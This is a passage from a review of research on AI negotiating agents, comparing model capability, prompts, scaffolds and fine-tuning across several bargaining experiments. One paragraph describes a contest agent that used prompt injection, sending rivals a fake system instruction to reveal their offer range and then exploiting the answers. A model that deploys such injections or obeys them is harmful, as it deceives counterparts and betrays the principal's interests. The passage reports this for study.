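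Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort led to faster deals, and so to less loss from delay, but had no significant effect on the deal rate, efficiency before delay or the split. This matches what Zhang and colleagues found with thinking budgets. The gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini is therefore unlikely to come from how long each model thinks.

The main results held, with exceptions for some models, in tests that changed the retail price, the seller's initial beliefs and the size of the Qwen model. Among Qwen models of the same generation, larger ones made fewer loss-making deals.

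### The Yale analysis of 15,000 negotiations

Capability played a bigger role in a second large experiment. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) relayed a Yale University notice, dated 5 December, about an analysis of which of five leading models comes out ahead and why. The notice did not name the models or the winner. Its description fits the price tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, which had five models and 15,000 negotiations. Four of the tournament's five authors work at Yale.

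OpenAI's o3 won that tournament in both roles. Bergemann and colleagues attribute its success as a seller to a high opening price followed by quick concessions. It first asked for 3.04 times its reservation value, while the other four models asked for about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other seller, and reached a deal in 95.6% of the cases where one was possible. As a buyer, however, it conceded the least. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the most as a buyer and ended its negotiations soonest. Despite these concessions, it closed the fewest deals, and it also got the smallest share.

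These patterns are correlations, since there are only five models and they differ in many other ways. A better model might have opened high and also done something else that raised its payoff.

Provider mattered much less in this tournament. Across both roles, OpenAI's and Google's stronger models each beat the weaker model from the same provider by about 17 points, while the two providers' averages were only about 5 points apart. One reason may be that the expert advice in the shared prompt made the models behave more alike. The tournament also had no Qwen model, and Qwen produced the most extreme results in the supply-chain game.

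In this tournament, patience came from the models' own behavior, since delay carried no penalty until the tenth and last round. As buyers, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed for 7.1 rounds and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 5.7. Similarly, GPT-5.2 took longer to sell than GPT-5-mini even though their discount factors were the same. Willingness to hold out is therefore partly a condition that an agent's principal sets, which competes with capability as an explanation, and partly something stronger models do better.

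### Provider profile as temperament or as skill

Liang and Xu call the differences between providers' models "bargaining profiles" and treat them as separate from capability. On this reading, two models can be equally good at working out what an offer is worth, and one will still make less demanding offers. The profile might come from the training data, the answers the provider rewards or the safety training, but the experiment was not designed to tell these apart.

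The Qwen results give this reading some support. A general lack of skill should make a model weak in both roles, but Qwen3-Max was the best buyer and the worst seller of the three flagships. The prompts may have contributed to this difference. The buyer's prompt described its private knowledge of demand as an advantage, while the seller's prompt described its lack of information as a disadvantage. A model that followed these cues would bargain hard as a buyer and softly as a seller. Qwen3-Max also favored the buyer role much more strongly than the baseline did, which would fit if better models follow such cues more closely, but nobody has tested this.

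The other reading is that a profile is negotiating skill that general ratings don't measure. A seller that keeps 21% of the surplus against Gemini 3 Pro, when a Gemini seller keeps 46%, has done its principal's task badly, even if it writes code well. Qwen3-Max also wasted value as a seller. Efficiency was 91.9% when it sold to GPT-5.2 and 94.0% when it sold to Gemini, but at least 97.9% in the other four mixed arrangements. Qwen was the seller in the only three loss-making contracts between flagships. Temperament alone would explain a low price but not a poorly chosen quantity. However, Qwen3-Max lost little surplus when it sold to a copy of itself, which is evidence against this reading.

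Liang and Xu describe bargaining power as "relational, not intrinsic", meaning that it depends on the opponent. But their flagship results fit a simpler description, in which each model has one fixed strength as a buyer and another as a seller, and the two sides' strengths add up. This predicts all nine buyer shares in the flagship table to within 3 points. Each model's strength in a given role seems to change little from one opponent to the next. That fits a role-specific skill well, though a stable temperament would produce the same pattern.

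If Qwen is a soft seller because of how its role is worded, a neutral prompt or a firm instruction should correct much of the problem. If it lacks the skill, it would need further training or help from other software. Until someone tests this, a general rating is a reasonable guide to which of one provider's models will get better terms, but a poor guide for choosing between providers. A principal choosing between providers would learn more from trial negotiations in the role its agent will have, against the models it is likely to meet.

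## What stronger negotiators do differently, and where they still fail

A stronger model could get better terms by opening with a more ambitious offer, conceding less, working out what the other side wants, or refusing a poor final offer. In some experiments, researchers changed one behavior, such as how high the seller opened, and measured its effect on the outcome. In others, they only observed that a behavior was correlated with better terms, which may have had another cause. Most of the experiments that changed a behavior used the same model on both sides, so they can show what helps a negotiator but not whether stronger models win because they do more of it.

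### Opening offers and anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number to pull later judgments towards it. A seller who opens with a high price may get more because the buyer bases the counteroffer on that price instead of on what the item is worth.

Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer, and the agents always settle halfway between their first offers. If the seller asks for 58 and the buyer offers 42, the price is 50. If the seller asks for 70 and the buyer still offers 42, the price is 56, and the seller's share of the surplus rises from 50% to 80%. The buyer could bring the price back to 50 by offering 30. If the seller asks for 90 and the buyer offers 42, the price is 66, which the buyer should refuse because it is more than the item is worth to them.

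To measure anchoring, Ríos and colleagues simulated 100 self-play sales, drawing the seller's cost at random from 20 to 40 and the buyer's value from 60 to 80. They placed the first offer and the final price on a scale from 0 at the seller's cost to 1 at the buyer's value. The rank correlation between the two positions was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean that a higher first offer on this scale always went with a higher final price.

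These correlations may overstate the influence of the opening, because both positions are calculated from the same cost and value. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every sale closes at 45. With a cost of 20 and a value of 60, the opening is at 0.75 and the price at 0.625. With a cost of 40 and a value of 80, they are at 0.25 and 0.125. Both positions fall by 0.5, although neither the opening nor the price has changed.

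The actual results were similar to this example. Ríos and colleagues found that both models often opened at 50 or another multiple of 5, whatever the item had cost. A seller who opens at 50 is unlikely to get more than that, and every buyer in this experiment valued the item at 60 or more. Two of the leading models of late 2025 therefore often gave up part of the surplus in their first message.

Liang and Xu found a similar pattern in their supply-chain game. When the buyer opened, the first and final quantities correlated at 0.911. But the buyer's secret demand affects both numbers, since a high-demand buyer has good reason to want about 80 units throughout. Liang and Xu describe the anchoring of quantities as moderate and that of payments as strong. Anchoring was weaker when the seller opened.

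### A test of high openings

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested anchoring in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* They took 161 items from Craigslist listings and gave each agent a target price. In one condition, the agents simply negotiated. In another, they told the seller to open above its target, without naming a figure, and in a third they also warned the buyer that the seller would do this. Each condition had 322 negotiations per model, with the same model on both sides.

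The table shows how much the price rose compared with the first condition, as a percentage of the gap between the two targets. The percentages are calculated from the researchers' reported averages.

| Model | Price rise, buyer not warned | Price rise, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | 44% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29% | 15% |

The instruction raised prices for all four models, and a warning removed only part of the effect. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. Without the instruction, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450.

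In this example, the final price rose by $300 although the opening offer rose by only $200, because the seller also conceded $100 less. So the instruction may have made sellers bargain harder throughout. To isolate anchoring, researchers would have to set the first offer themselves and leave the rest of the seller's instructions unchanged.

Takenami and colleagues also had the agents fill in a satisfaction questionnaire. In 32 of the 50 transcript pairs they compared, the GPT-4o buyer reported higher satisfaction after the high opening offer, even though it had paid more. They suggest that a discount from an inflated price looks like a success. A principal who relies on the agent's own account could therefore mistake a bad deal for a good one.

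Stronger models may gain from opening higher, but the evidence is only correlational. In the price tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, the winner, o3, opened with the highest prices when selling. In Project Deal, the Opus agent asked for $60 for the ruby that the Haiku agent listed at $40.

### Concessions and leverage

After the opening offers, each side has to decide how quickly to concede. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and models make concessions when negotiating the sale of a house. Both sides knew the asking price of $240,000. The seller could not accept less than $225,000, and the buyer could not pay more than $235,000. The results for people came from an earlier experiment, and the researchers added 100 self-play negotiations for each of four small OpenAI models.

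They fitted a curve to each side's offers:

y(x) = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn and y is the offer. Because tanh is S-shaped, the curve can represent a negotiator who holds firm, gives way, and then holds firm again. The parameter a sets how fast the offers move, b is half the total movement, c sets when the movement happens, and d is the middle of the curve.

Shah and colleagues derived two measures from it. Burstiness is the highest speed of concession, which they calculate by multiplying a and b after rescaling both. The rigidity index is the fraction of the negotiation that falls outside the period of rapid concession:

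rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

where T is the number of turns. In a negotiation of six turns with a = 1, the rapid period lasts 1.32 turns and the index is 0.78. With a = 0.3, it lasts 4.4 turns and the index is 0.27.

| Negotiators | Median price | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
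| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

People typically split the surplus evenly, while two of the models usually settled at the lowest price the seller would accept. The rigidity index describes the timing of concessions, not toughness. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers had the lowest rigidity in the table and typically got the whole surplus, while GPT-4o-mini's sellers had the highest and typically got none.

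In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues gave one side or both more leverage, or less. A strong seller had several interested buyers and no need for money, while a weak one had to sell in a recession. A strong buyer was an investor with other houses to choose from, and a weak one had young children and no other leads. Since the researchers assigned these situations, any consistent difference in price would be an effect of leverage. These are the median prices when the agents also had details of the house and of recent sales nearby:

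| Situation | Expected effect on price | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | Higher | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $226,300 |
| Weak buyer | Higher | $233,800 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $233,800 |
| Strong buyer | Lower | $230,000 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Weak seller | Lower | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano each settled at the same price in all four situations, but at opposite ends of the bargaining zone. As a seller, o4-mini did worst when its bargaining position was strong, and as a buyer it conceded fastest when it had the advantage.

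The models' lack of response to leverage is partly defensible, because the prompts described each side's situation in words but left its price limit unchanged. An agent that looked only at the limits would treat all the situations alike. Conceding faster from a stronger position is harder to defend. The buyers' tendency to aim for $225,000 is weak evidence of a flaw, since the prompts for strong and weak buyers gave that figure as the target price.

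Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but results from four small models from one provider are not enough to establish this. The evidence on more capable models is also only correlational. Among these models, the better negotiators were not simply the ones that conceded least. For example, in the tournament it won, o3 held firm as a buyer but conceded quickly as a seller.

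### Knowing what the other side wants

When a deal has many terms, a negotiator can concede a term the other side values and ask for something else in return. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), by a team at Salesforce, tests whether models do this when they know the other side's priorities. The agents negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery time, trade-in value, interior and warranty. Each agent had private weights for how much it valued each term.

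The team ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, giving a ranked summary of the other side's preferences to neither agent, only the buyer, only the seller, or both. In the prompt, the team also instructed informed agents how to use the summary, for instance never to concede something the other side wanted without getting something in return. Both agents used the open model Qwen3-235B. In the table, 0 is the value of walking away and 1 is the value of an agent's ideal contract.

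| Who knew the other side's preferences | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller did not help the seller, and it appeared to help the buyer. The buyer's average gain of 0.069 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seller's average loss of 0.044 could be. More of these negotiations also failed. If the averages cover only completed deals, as they do in the team's second experiment, then counting each failure as 0 eliminates the buyer's gain (0.57 before and 0.56 after) and lowers the seller's result from 0.39 to 0.31.

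The agents did notice what the other side wanted. The researchers used another model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning and compared them with the other side's five most important preferences. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers' accuracy was above roughly 0.7. One informed buyer correctly noted before making any offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service. The accuracy of these buyers is not very impressive, since their prompts included the seller's preferences. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, which is better evidence that the models can infer preferences.

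The agents mostly failed to ask for anything in return for their concessions. For every turn in which an agent moved towards what it thought the other side wanted, the team measured whether the same offer also improved the agent's own most important terms:

own gain = (1/K) × Σ sign(θ_k) × Δ_k

Here K is the number of the agent's top priorities, θ_k is the agent's weight on priority k, and Δ_k is the change in that term as a fraction of its permitted range. Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a late delivery date. If it adds the luxury interior that the buyer wants and raises the price by a tenth of the range, its gain is (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05. If it adds the interior and asks for nothing in return, its gain is 0.

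The average gain on turns with concessions was usually near zero or negative. When the buyer and seller preferred different options, such as different interiors, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got nearly the same price as those who did not, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

The first price either agent named was a much better predictor of the final price than how much the agents cared about price. This is again only a correlation, but it suggests that the agents adjusted that first price instead of calculating what each term was worth to them.

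In the second experiment, the team required both agents to plan a trade before each offer, stating what they would give and what they would ask for. The plans did not bring the contracts closer to the most efficient ones. Among informed agents, failures rose from 13% to 20%, though this could be due to chance. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering accessories and asking for a $5,000 allowance. Each proposal made sense by itself, but the seller's undid the trade the buyer had just suggested.

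The team repeated both experiments with DeepSeek-R1. Informing only the seller again helped the buyer, by 0.070, and trade plans again brought no clear benefit. DeepSeek's buyers were more accommodating than Qwen's, so the better-established finding is that sellers tend to concede without compensation.

More recent models may be better at using information about their counterparts. In TERMS-Bench, knowing the counterpart's true characteristics helped Claude Opus 4.7 far more than GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that using this information is one of the steps where stronger models gain most. But those negotiations were over a single price, so it is unclear whether Opus would make good trade-offs in a car deal with ten terms.

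### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without this reasoning in three games, played in English, German and Italian. In Deal or No Deal, two agents discuss how to divide some items and then submit secret proposals. If they claim the same item, both get nothing. In Clean Up, each agent sees only its own grid of objects, and the two must make their grids identical. In Air Balloon Survival, they agree on which items to keep in a sinking balloon without exceeding its weight limit.

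The same model played both sides. The score, from 0 to 100, combines the percentage of games that the agents finished within the rules with the quality of their results. These are the averages over all games and languages:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 | +31.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4 | 90.5 | +29.1 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 | +24.0 |
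| Qwen3 80B | 19.0 | 75.0 | +56.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7 | 15.1 | −20.6 |

With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 gained 31.4 points (about 51%) but cost almost four times as much to run. GPT-5-mini scored nearly as high at a much lower cost. Llama's reasoning version did worse, but it is a separate model that DeepSeek had trained further, so the difference may come from that training. Qwen3 also has separate versions with and without reasoning. The results for GPT-5 and Claude are better evidence of the effect of reasoning, because the researchers switched it on and off in the same model.

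Models that produced more text did not always play better. Hakimov and colleagues used GPT-5 to find loops, defined as thoughts or actions repeated at least three times, in the other models' reasoning. Loops appeared in 0.2% of Claude's reasoning passages, 34.3% of Llama's and 54.5% of Nemotron's, and the last two models scored poorly. But Qwen3 played well despite loops in 60.3% of its passages. It also produced almost four times as much text as most other models, so the repetition increased the computation needed for its good results.

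These scores measure joint success, not which agent gets more. In Clean Up, the agents have no conflict of interest over the final result. In Air Balloon Survival, the score is the harmonic mean of the two sides' results, which penalises inequality. If one agent gets 0.9 of its best possible result and the other gets 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the harmonic mean is 0.45. An agent that used its reasoning to take more from the other side would therefore lower the score.

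The anchoring experiment by Takenami and colleagues provides some evidence that a stronger negotiator gains individually. When o1, a reasoning model, replaced GPT-4o as the buyer against a GPT-4o seller, it got better prices in every condition. Without a warning, however, a high opening offer still raised the price o1 paid by 28% of the gap between the targets, about as much as for GPT-4o. With a warning, the rise was 14% for o1 and 22% for GPT-4o. In one apartment negotiation with a warning, the seller opened at $2,850, and GPT-4o paid $2,400 while o1 paid $1,950.

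QwQ, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5, was less affected by a high opening than Qwen2.5, even without a warning. The price rose by 18% of the gap with QwQ, compared with 29% with Qwen2.5. With a warning, the high opening had no effect on QwQ's average price.

Reasoning seems to help an agent get better terms, particularly when it knows what tactic to expect. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that larger thinking budgets do not reliably improve bargaining results, since an agent that already reasons enough to check the value of an offer may gain little from reasoning longer.

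### When stubbornness beats skill

A capable agent can still lose to a simple opponent that refuses to concede. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had nine language-model variants and several simpler programs negotiate how to divide a set of items. They treated the choice of negotiator as a move in a larger game. They estimated how each negotiator did against the others and used the results to calculate which choices would be stable and how much a principal would gain by switching negotiators.

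The Gemini and Claude models showed systematic weaknesses against a rigid strategy called Tough. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable and had the best combination of total gains and fairness. GPT-4o is older than o3-mini, so resistance to exploitation is not explained simply by a model being new or reasoning before it answers.

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* (2026) measures exploitability in auctions, markets and public goods games, in which players choose how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone. Researchers can calculate the Nash equilibrium of these games, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The models systematically departed from this equilibrium. They conceded too much, gave way to anchoring and pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games.

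Departing from equilibrium is not always a mistake. Suppose two players have 10 each, and every unit that one of them contributes gives each player 0.75. In equilibrium neither contributes, and both keep 10. If both contribute everything, each gets 20 × 0.75 = 15. But if only one contributes everything and the other contributes nothing, the contributor gets 7.5 and the other gets 17.5. Self-play would not reveal this weakness, because the generous strategy does well against a copy of itself.

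In haggling, stubbornness works because a lopsided deal is still better than no deal. If the item costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer, and a stubborn seller never accepts less than 58, the buyer gains 2 by agreeing and 0 by refusing. A buyer who cares only about its payoff should agree if the two will never meet again and it has no other seller. Being better at calculating payoffs doesn't help, since it leads to the same answer. A weak buyer may mistakenly walk away, but a capable one reliably accepts and leaves the seller with 90% of the surplus.

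Stubbornness has a downside when both sides try it. Suppose a stubborn buyer likewise never pays more than 42, and two flexible agents settle on 50.

| | Flexible buyer | Stubborn buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible seller | Seller 10, buyer 10 | Seller 2, buyer 18 |
| Stubborn seller | Seller 18, buyer 2 | No deal |

If a fraction q of buyers are stubborn, a stubborn seller earns 18 × (1 − q) on average and a flexible seller earns 10 − 8q. The stubborn seller earns more as long as q is below 0.8. If 80% of buyers and 80% of sellers were stubborn, 64% of negotiations would fail. A rigid rule can therefore do very well in a test against accommodating models but badly in a market where many others use it.

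A flexible buyer has some protection if it can go elsewhere. If another seller offers 50, it should refuse to pay 58. Without another offer, it could still discourage stubborn sellers by sometimes refusing lopsided offers. A seller earns 18 if the buyer accepts 58 and a certain 10 by settling on 50, so insisting on 58 earns more on average only if the buyer accepts more than 10/18, or 56%, of the time. But every refusal costs the buyer 2, and the threat works only on sellers who know about it. Closing nearly every feasible deal, as most models in TERMS-Bench did, is efficient, but if real opponents learned that an agent almost always agrees in the end, they would have a reason to hold out.

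## Whether instructions, added software or training offset a weaker model

A principal who can't use the best model can write better instructions for a weaker one, train it further, or run it inside a scaffold, which is software that adds steps such as planning. Each could reduce a stronger model's advantage, but the other side may be able to use the same methods.

### A competition between prompts

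In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues held a contest in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports over 180,000 negotiations in total. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so there was no capability gap. In the final round, each of 197 agents negotiated with every other agent in both roles, over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract.

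The prompts made a large difference. In the rental exercise, the least successful agent averaged 1,378 points and the most successful 2,460, and deal rates ranged from 39% to 87%. Each agent played 392 negotiations per exercise, so luck explains little of the variation. Imas, Lee and Misra likewise kept the model fixed in their 2025 experiment and varied who wrote the prompts. Payoffs again differed without any capability gap.

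To find out what the successful prompts had in common, Vaccaro's team had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive and pressing one's own interests, for example with an ambitious first offer. A prompt could score high on both. One researcher rated a fifth of the prompts by hand, and agreement with GPT-4.5 was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect.

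Warmer agents reached more deals and tended to do better on all the main measures, including the value they created and claimed. Dominant agents earned more points when they reached a deal, but those deals created less value in total. Dominance did not reliably increase the number of deals.

Deals failed often enough for warmth to raise an agent's average score. In the contract exercises, an agent got 500 points if the talks failed. If a completed deal brought it 2,500 points, it would average 1,700 by closing 60% of its negotiations and 1,900 by closing 70%. To average 1,900 by bargaining harder while closing only 60%, it would have to get 2,833 points per deal.

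One contestant's agent, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible, and it did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth alone was not enough. In the same article, Curhan cautions that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side treats it coldly, so warmth may matter less when power is very unequal.

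These are correlations, and people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes a more direct test, in which researchers vary an agent's warmth and dominance in small steps. The benefit of warmth seems to come more from keeping the other side engaged than from winning a larger share. In the benchmark PieArena, Zhu and colleagues found that models with better reputations than their opponents took slightly smaller shares of the surplus, and that models that lied more took slightly larger ones.

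### Preparation and trickery

The prompt for the overall winner, "NegoMate", required it to work out in writing its goals, the value of each term, its walk-away limit and the other side's likely priorities, and then choose a strategy, before it negotiated. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. GPT-4o-mini does not generate reasoning before it answers unless prompted to. Much of the prompt's benefit may come from adding this step, which newer reasoning models take anyway, so it might help them less.

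The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message to another model. It sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from opening to final, and promised that it would not see the answers. It then used the answers to press for better terms. Its counterparts rated the experience among the worst in the competition. A weak model could use this method against a stronger one, but only if the stronger one followed the hidden commands. NegoMate's prompt already contained safeguards against revealing its strategy.

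The competition shows that a good prompt can make GPT-4o-mini a much better negotiator than a bad prompt does. No stronger model took part, so we can't tell from it whether a well-instructed GPT-4o-mini can match one. In the price tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, shared expert advice did not remove the large differences between models.

### Aggressive instructions in Project Deal

Anthropic found no measurable benefit from aggressive instructions in Project Deal, and the model mattered more than the instructions in Project Swap. These results are compatible with those of the competition, where dominant agents got better terms in the deals they completed but did not reliably complete more deals. Aggression alone would therefore probably not help much overall.

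The prompts also varied far less in Project Deal than in the competition. Project Deal's prompts all came from the same kind of short interview, so an aggressive one may have differed from the others by only a few lines. In the competition, people wrote entire strategies, ranging from ruthless to therapeutic. The organisers also told the model, before each prompt, to forget everything it knew about negotiation and follow only the advice given. In pilot tests this instruction made agents follow the prompts more closely, so it probably increased the differences between them.

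How important instructions appear therefore depends on how much they vary, as with the patience settings in Liang and Xu's prompts. A principal who already has a sensible prompt will probably gain little by adding "negotiate hard", but one whose prompt causes many deals to fail could gain a lot by rewriting it.

### What a scaffold adds

Zhu and colleagues also used PieArena to test software added to the model. The scenarios come from business-school negotiation courses and include a job offer, the price of a service and a licence with payments that depend on regulatory approval. The parties have up to six rounds, and each knows only its own payoffs and its own alternative to a deal. The researchers selected 13 of 326 available models, partly by checking that each model walked away when no deal could benefit both sides.

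They paired each model with a copy of itself to measure how much surplus it created, and with the other models to rank negotiating skill. The ranking comes from their statistical model of shares:

log(s / (1 − s)) = (θ_A − θ_B) + first-speaker effect + role effect

Here, s is model A's expected share of the surplus, and θ_A and θ_B are the two models' skill levels. If the other effects are zero, a skill lead of 0.8 gives A 69% of the surplus and a lead of 0.2 gives it 55%. A ranking based only on wins would count a 51% share the same as a 90% share. The researchers also fit all the negotiations at once, so the ranking does not depend on the order in which models met, whereas Elo ratings can.

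The scaffold has two parts. The first keeps track of the negotiation and prompts the model to take the other side's perspective and infer what it wants. The second sets a goal and tactics for the current round. The model then negotiates with this material in its context.

The table shows the percentage of the possible surplus that two copies of a model realised in the job-offer exercise. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the fraction of the previously missed surplus that the scaffold recovered.

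| Model | Without scaffold | With scaffold | Missed surplus recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% | 22% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% | 74% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 81.4% | 89.1% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% | 43% |

GPT-5 gained little, partly because it had little room to improve. But it also recovered a smaller fraction of what it had missed, and its improvement could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model in Project Deal, gained about as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The size of the benefit therefore seems to depend on how well a model already handles this kind of task, and its general strength is only a rough guide to that.

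Grok 3 with the scaffold matched GPT-5 without it, but Gemini 2.5 Flash with the scaffold was still 10 points behind. The ranking from games between different models is better evidence of which models get more of the surplus. In negotiations over several issues, the scaffold moved ERNIE 4.5 from 12th place to 7th and Grok 3 mini from 11th to 8th. In price haggling, GPT-5 led clearly without the scaffold and by a smaller margin with it.

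PieArena's scaffold helped, but in the Salesforce team's car-sale experiment, requiring agents to plan a trade before each offer brought no clear benefit. PieArena's scaffold also has the model track the other side's preferences, which may help it make plans that fit the conversation. The experiments also used different models and exercises, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

A scaffold can also cause mistakes. In the negotiations over several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculation accuracy fell from 80.0% to 56.8% with the scaffold, and Grok 3 mini's fell from 80.6% to 62.5%. GPT-5.2 remained at 100%. The researchers suggest that the extra text overloads weaker models, which already must handle long instructions and scoring rules. Having ordinary software calculate the payoffs might avoid this problem.

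### Students against GPT-5

A principal could also negotiate without an agent. Zhu and colleagues tested this by having students at the end of a business-school negotiation course bargain with GPT-5 over the price of a property. Across 68 negotiations, students got 39.7% of the surplus on average and GPT-5 got 60.3%. GPT-5's share was significantly larger than the students' with or without the scaffold, and the scaffold did not significantly increase it.

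The students then received coaching on negotiations with several issues and faced GPT-5 with its scaffold in a hiring exercise. In 40 negotiations, they averaged 53.8% and GPT-5 averaged 46.2%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), which implies that the students' true average could be roughly 47% to 61%, so they may have been level with GPT-5 or well ahead of it. The coaching may have helped, but the exercise changed at the same time. The students also always played the seller in the property exercise, whereas the researchers assigned roles at random in the hiring exercise.

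### Training a small model to bargain

Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, and then tested them against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. The experiment therefore directly measures how a weak model does against stronger ones after training.

In the first stage, the small models learned by imitation. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 negotiated with each other, and the researchers filtered the transcripts and split them into single turns. The small models learned to produce each turn from what had come before. In the second stage, they learned by trial and error against GPT-4.1, a method called reinforcement learning. A model played the same negotiation eight times, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The score was

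R = 0.5 × format + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + share of surplus

The first two terms reward commands that the negotiation software can read and carry out. The third penalises an agent for accepting a worse offer than one it had already refused, or for making a worse offer than one the other side had rejected. Each term ranges from 0 to 1, and the last is 0 if there is no deal.

| Result | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
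|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share against GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer's share against o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller's deal rate against GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller's deal rate against o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for good terms, which raised their shares in the deals they completed but usually made more deals fail. Reinforcement learning reversed both changes, leaving the models within 2 percentage points of where they had started on most measures.

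Imitation helped the 8B buyer most because it also raised the buyer's deal rate against GPT-4.1, from 53.5% to 69.8%. Multiplying share by deal rate gives 12.0% of the possible surplus before training and 28.5% afterwards. The five leading models in the tournament averaged about 40% when buying from GPT-4.1 on the same 400 listings, so imitation closed a little more than half of the gap.

The 14B seller did not benefit in the same way. Against o3-mini, it obtained about 31% of the possible surplus before training. Imitation training greatly increased its share of the surplus in completed deals, but it then reached a deal in only 41.0% of negotiations. Since imitation raised the share in completed deals by at most 40 points in any test, the seller can have obtained no more than about 30% of the possible surplus after training.

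Bergemann and colleagues trace the conflict between the training stages to the score, which favours closing a deal because walking away never earns any surplus. The score's last term is also 0 whether an agent walks away or accepts a loss. In cases without a bargaining zone, the 8B seller sold to o3-mini below its limit 4.00% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.50% after reinforcement learning. The researchers propose an explicit penalty for such deals.

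This explanation is incomplete. When a bargaining zone exists, a failed deal earns nothing, so a model that maximised the last term would find the best balance between share and deal rate. Yet after reinforcement learning, the 8B buyer's share against GPT-4.1 was only 20.4%. Even if it had closed every deal, it would have obtained less than the 28.5% it got after imitation. The other three terms make up 60% of the maximum score and may have steered training away from the surplus.

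A buyer can hold out for a better price and still close deals. Among the tournament's buyers, o3, which held firm, had both the largest share in completed deals (47.2%) and the highest deal rate (98.0%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was cautious and conceded quickly, had the lowest of both (24.3% and 86.4%). This is only a correlation, but it suggests that teaching a weak buyer to concede more is a poor way to prevent failed deals. An agent can also be friendly without giving way on price.

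### If the stronger side uses the same aids

A stronger party can usually buy the same scaffold or copy the same prompt, so the aid narrows the gap only if it helps the weaker model more. Suppose a strong model has a skill lead of 0.8 on PieArena's scale, which gives it 69% of the surplus, and a scaffold adds 0.6 to the weaker model's skill but only 0.1 to the stronger one's. If only the weaker side uses the scaffold, the stronger side's share falls to 55%. If both use it, the stronger side gets 57%, so the weaker side keeps most of its gain.

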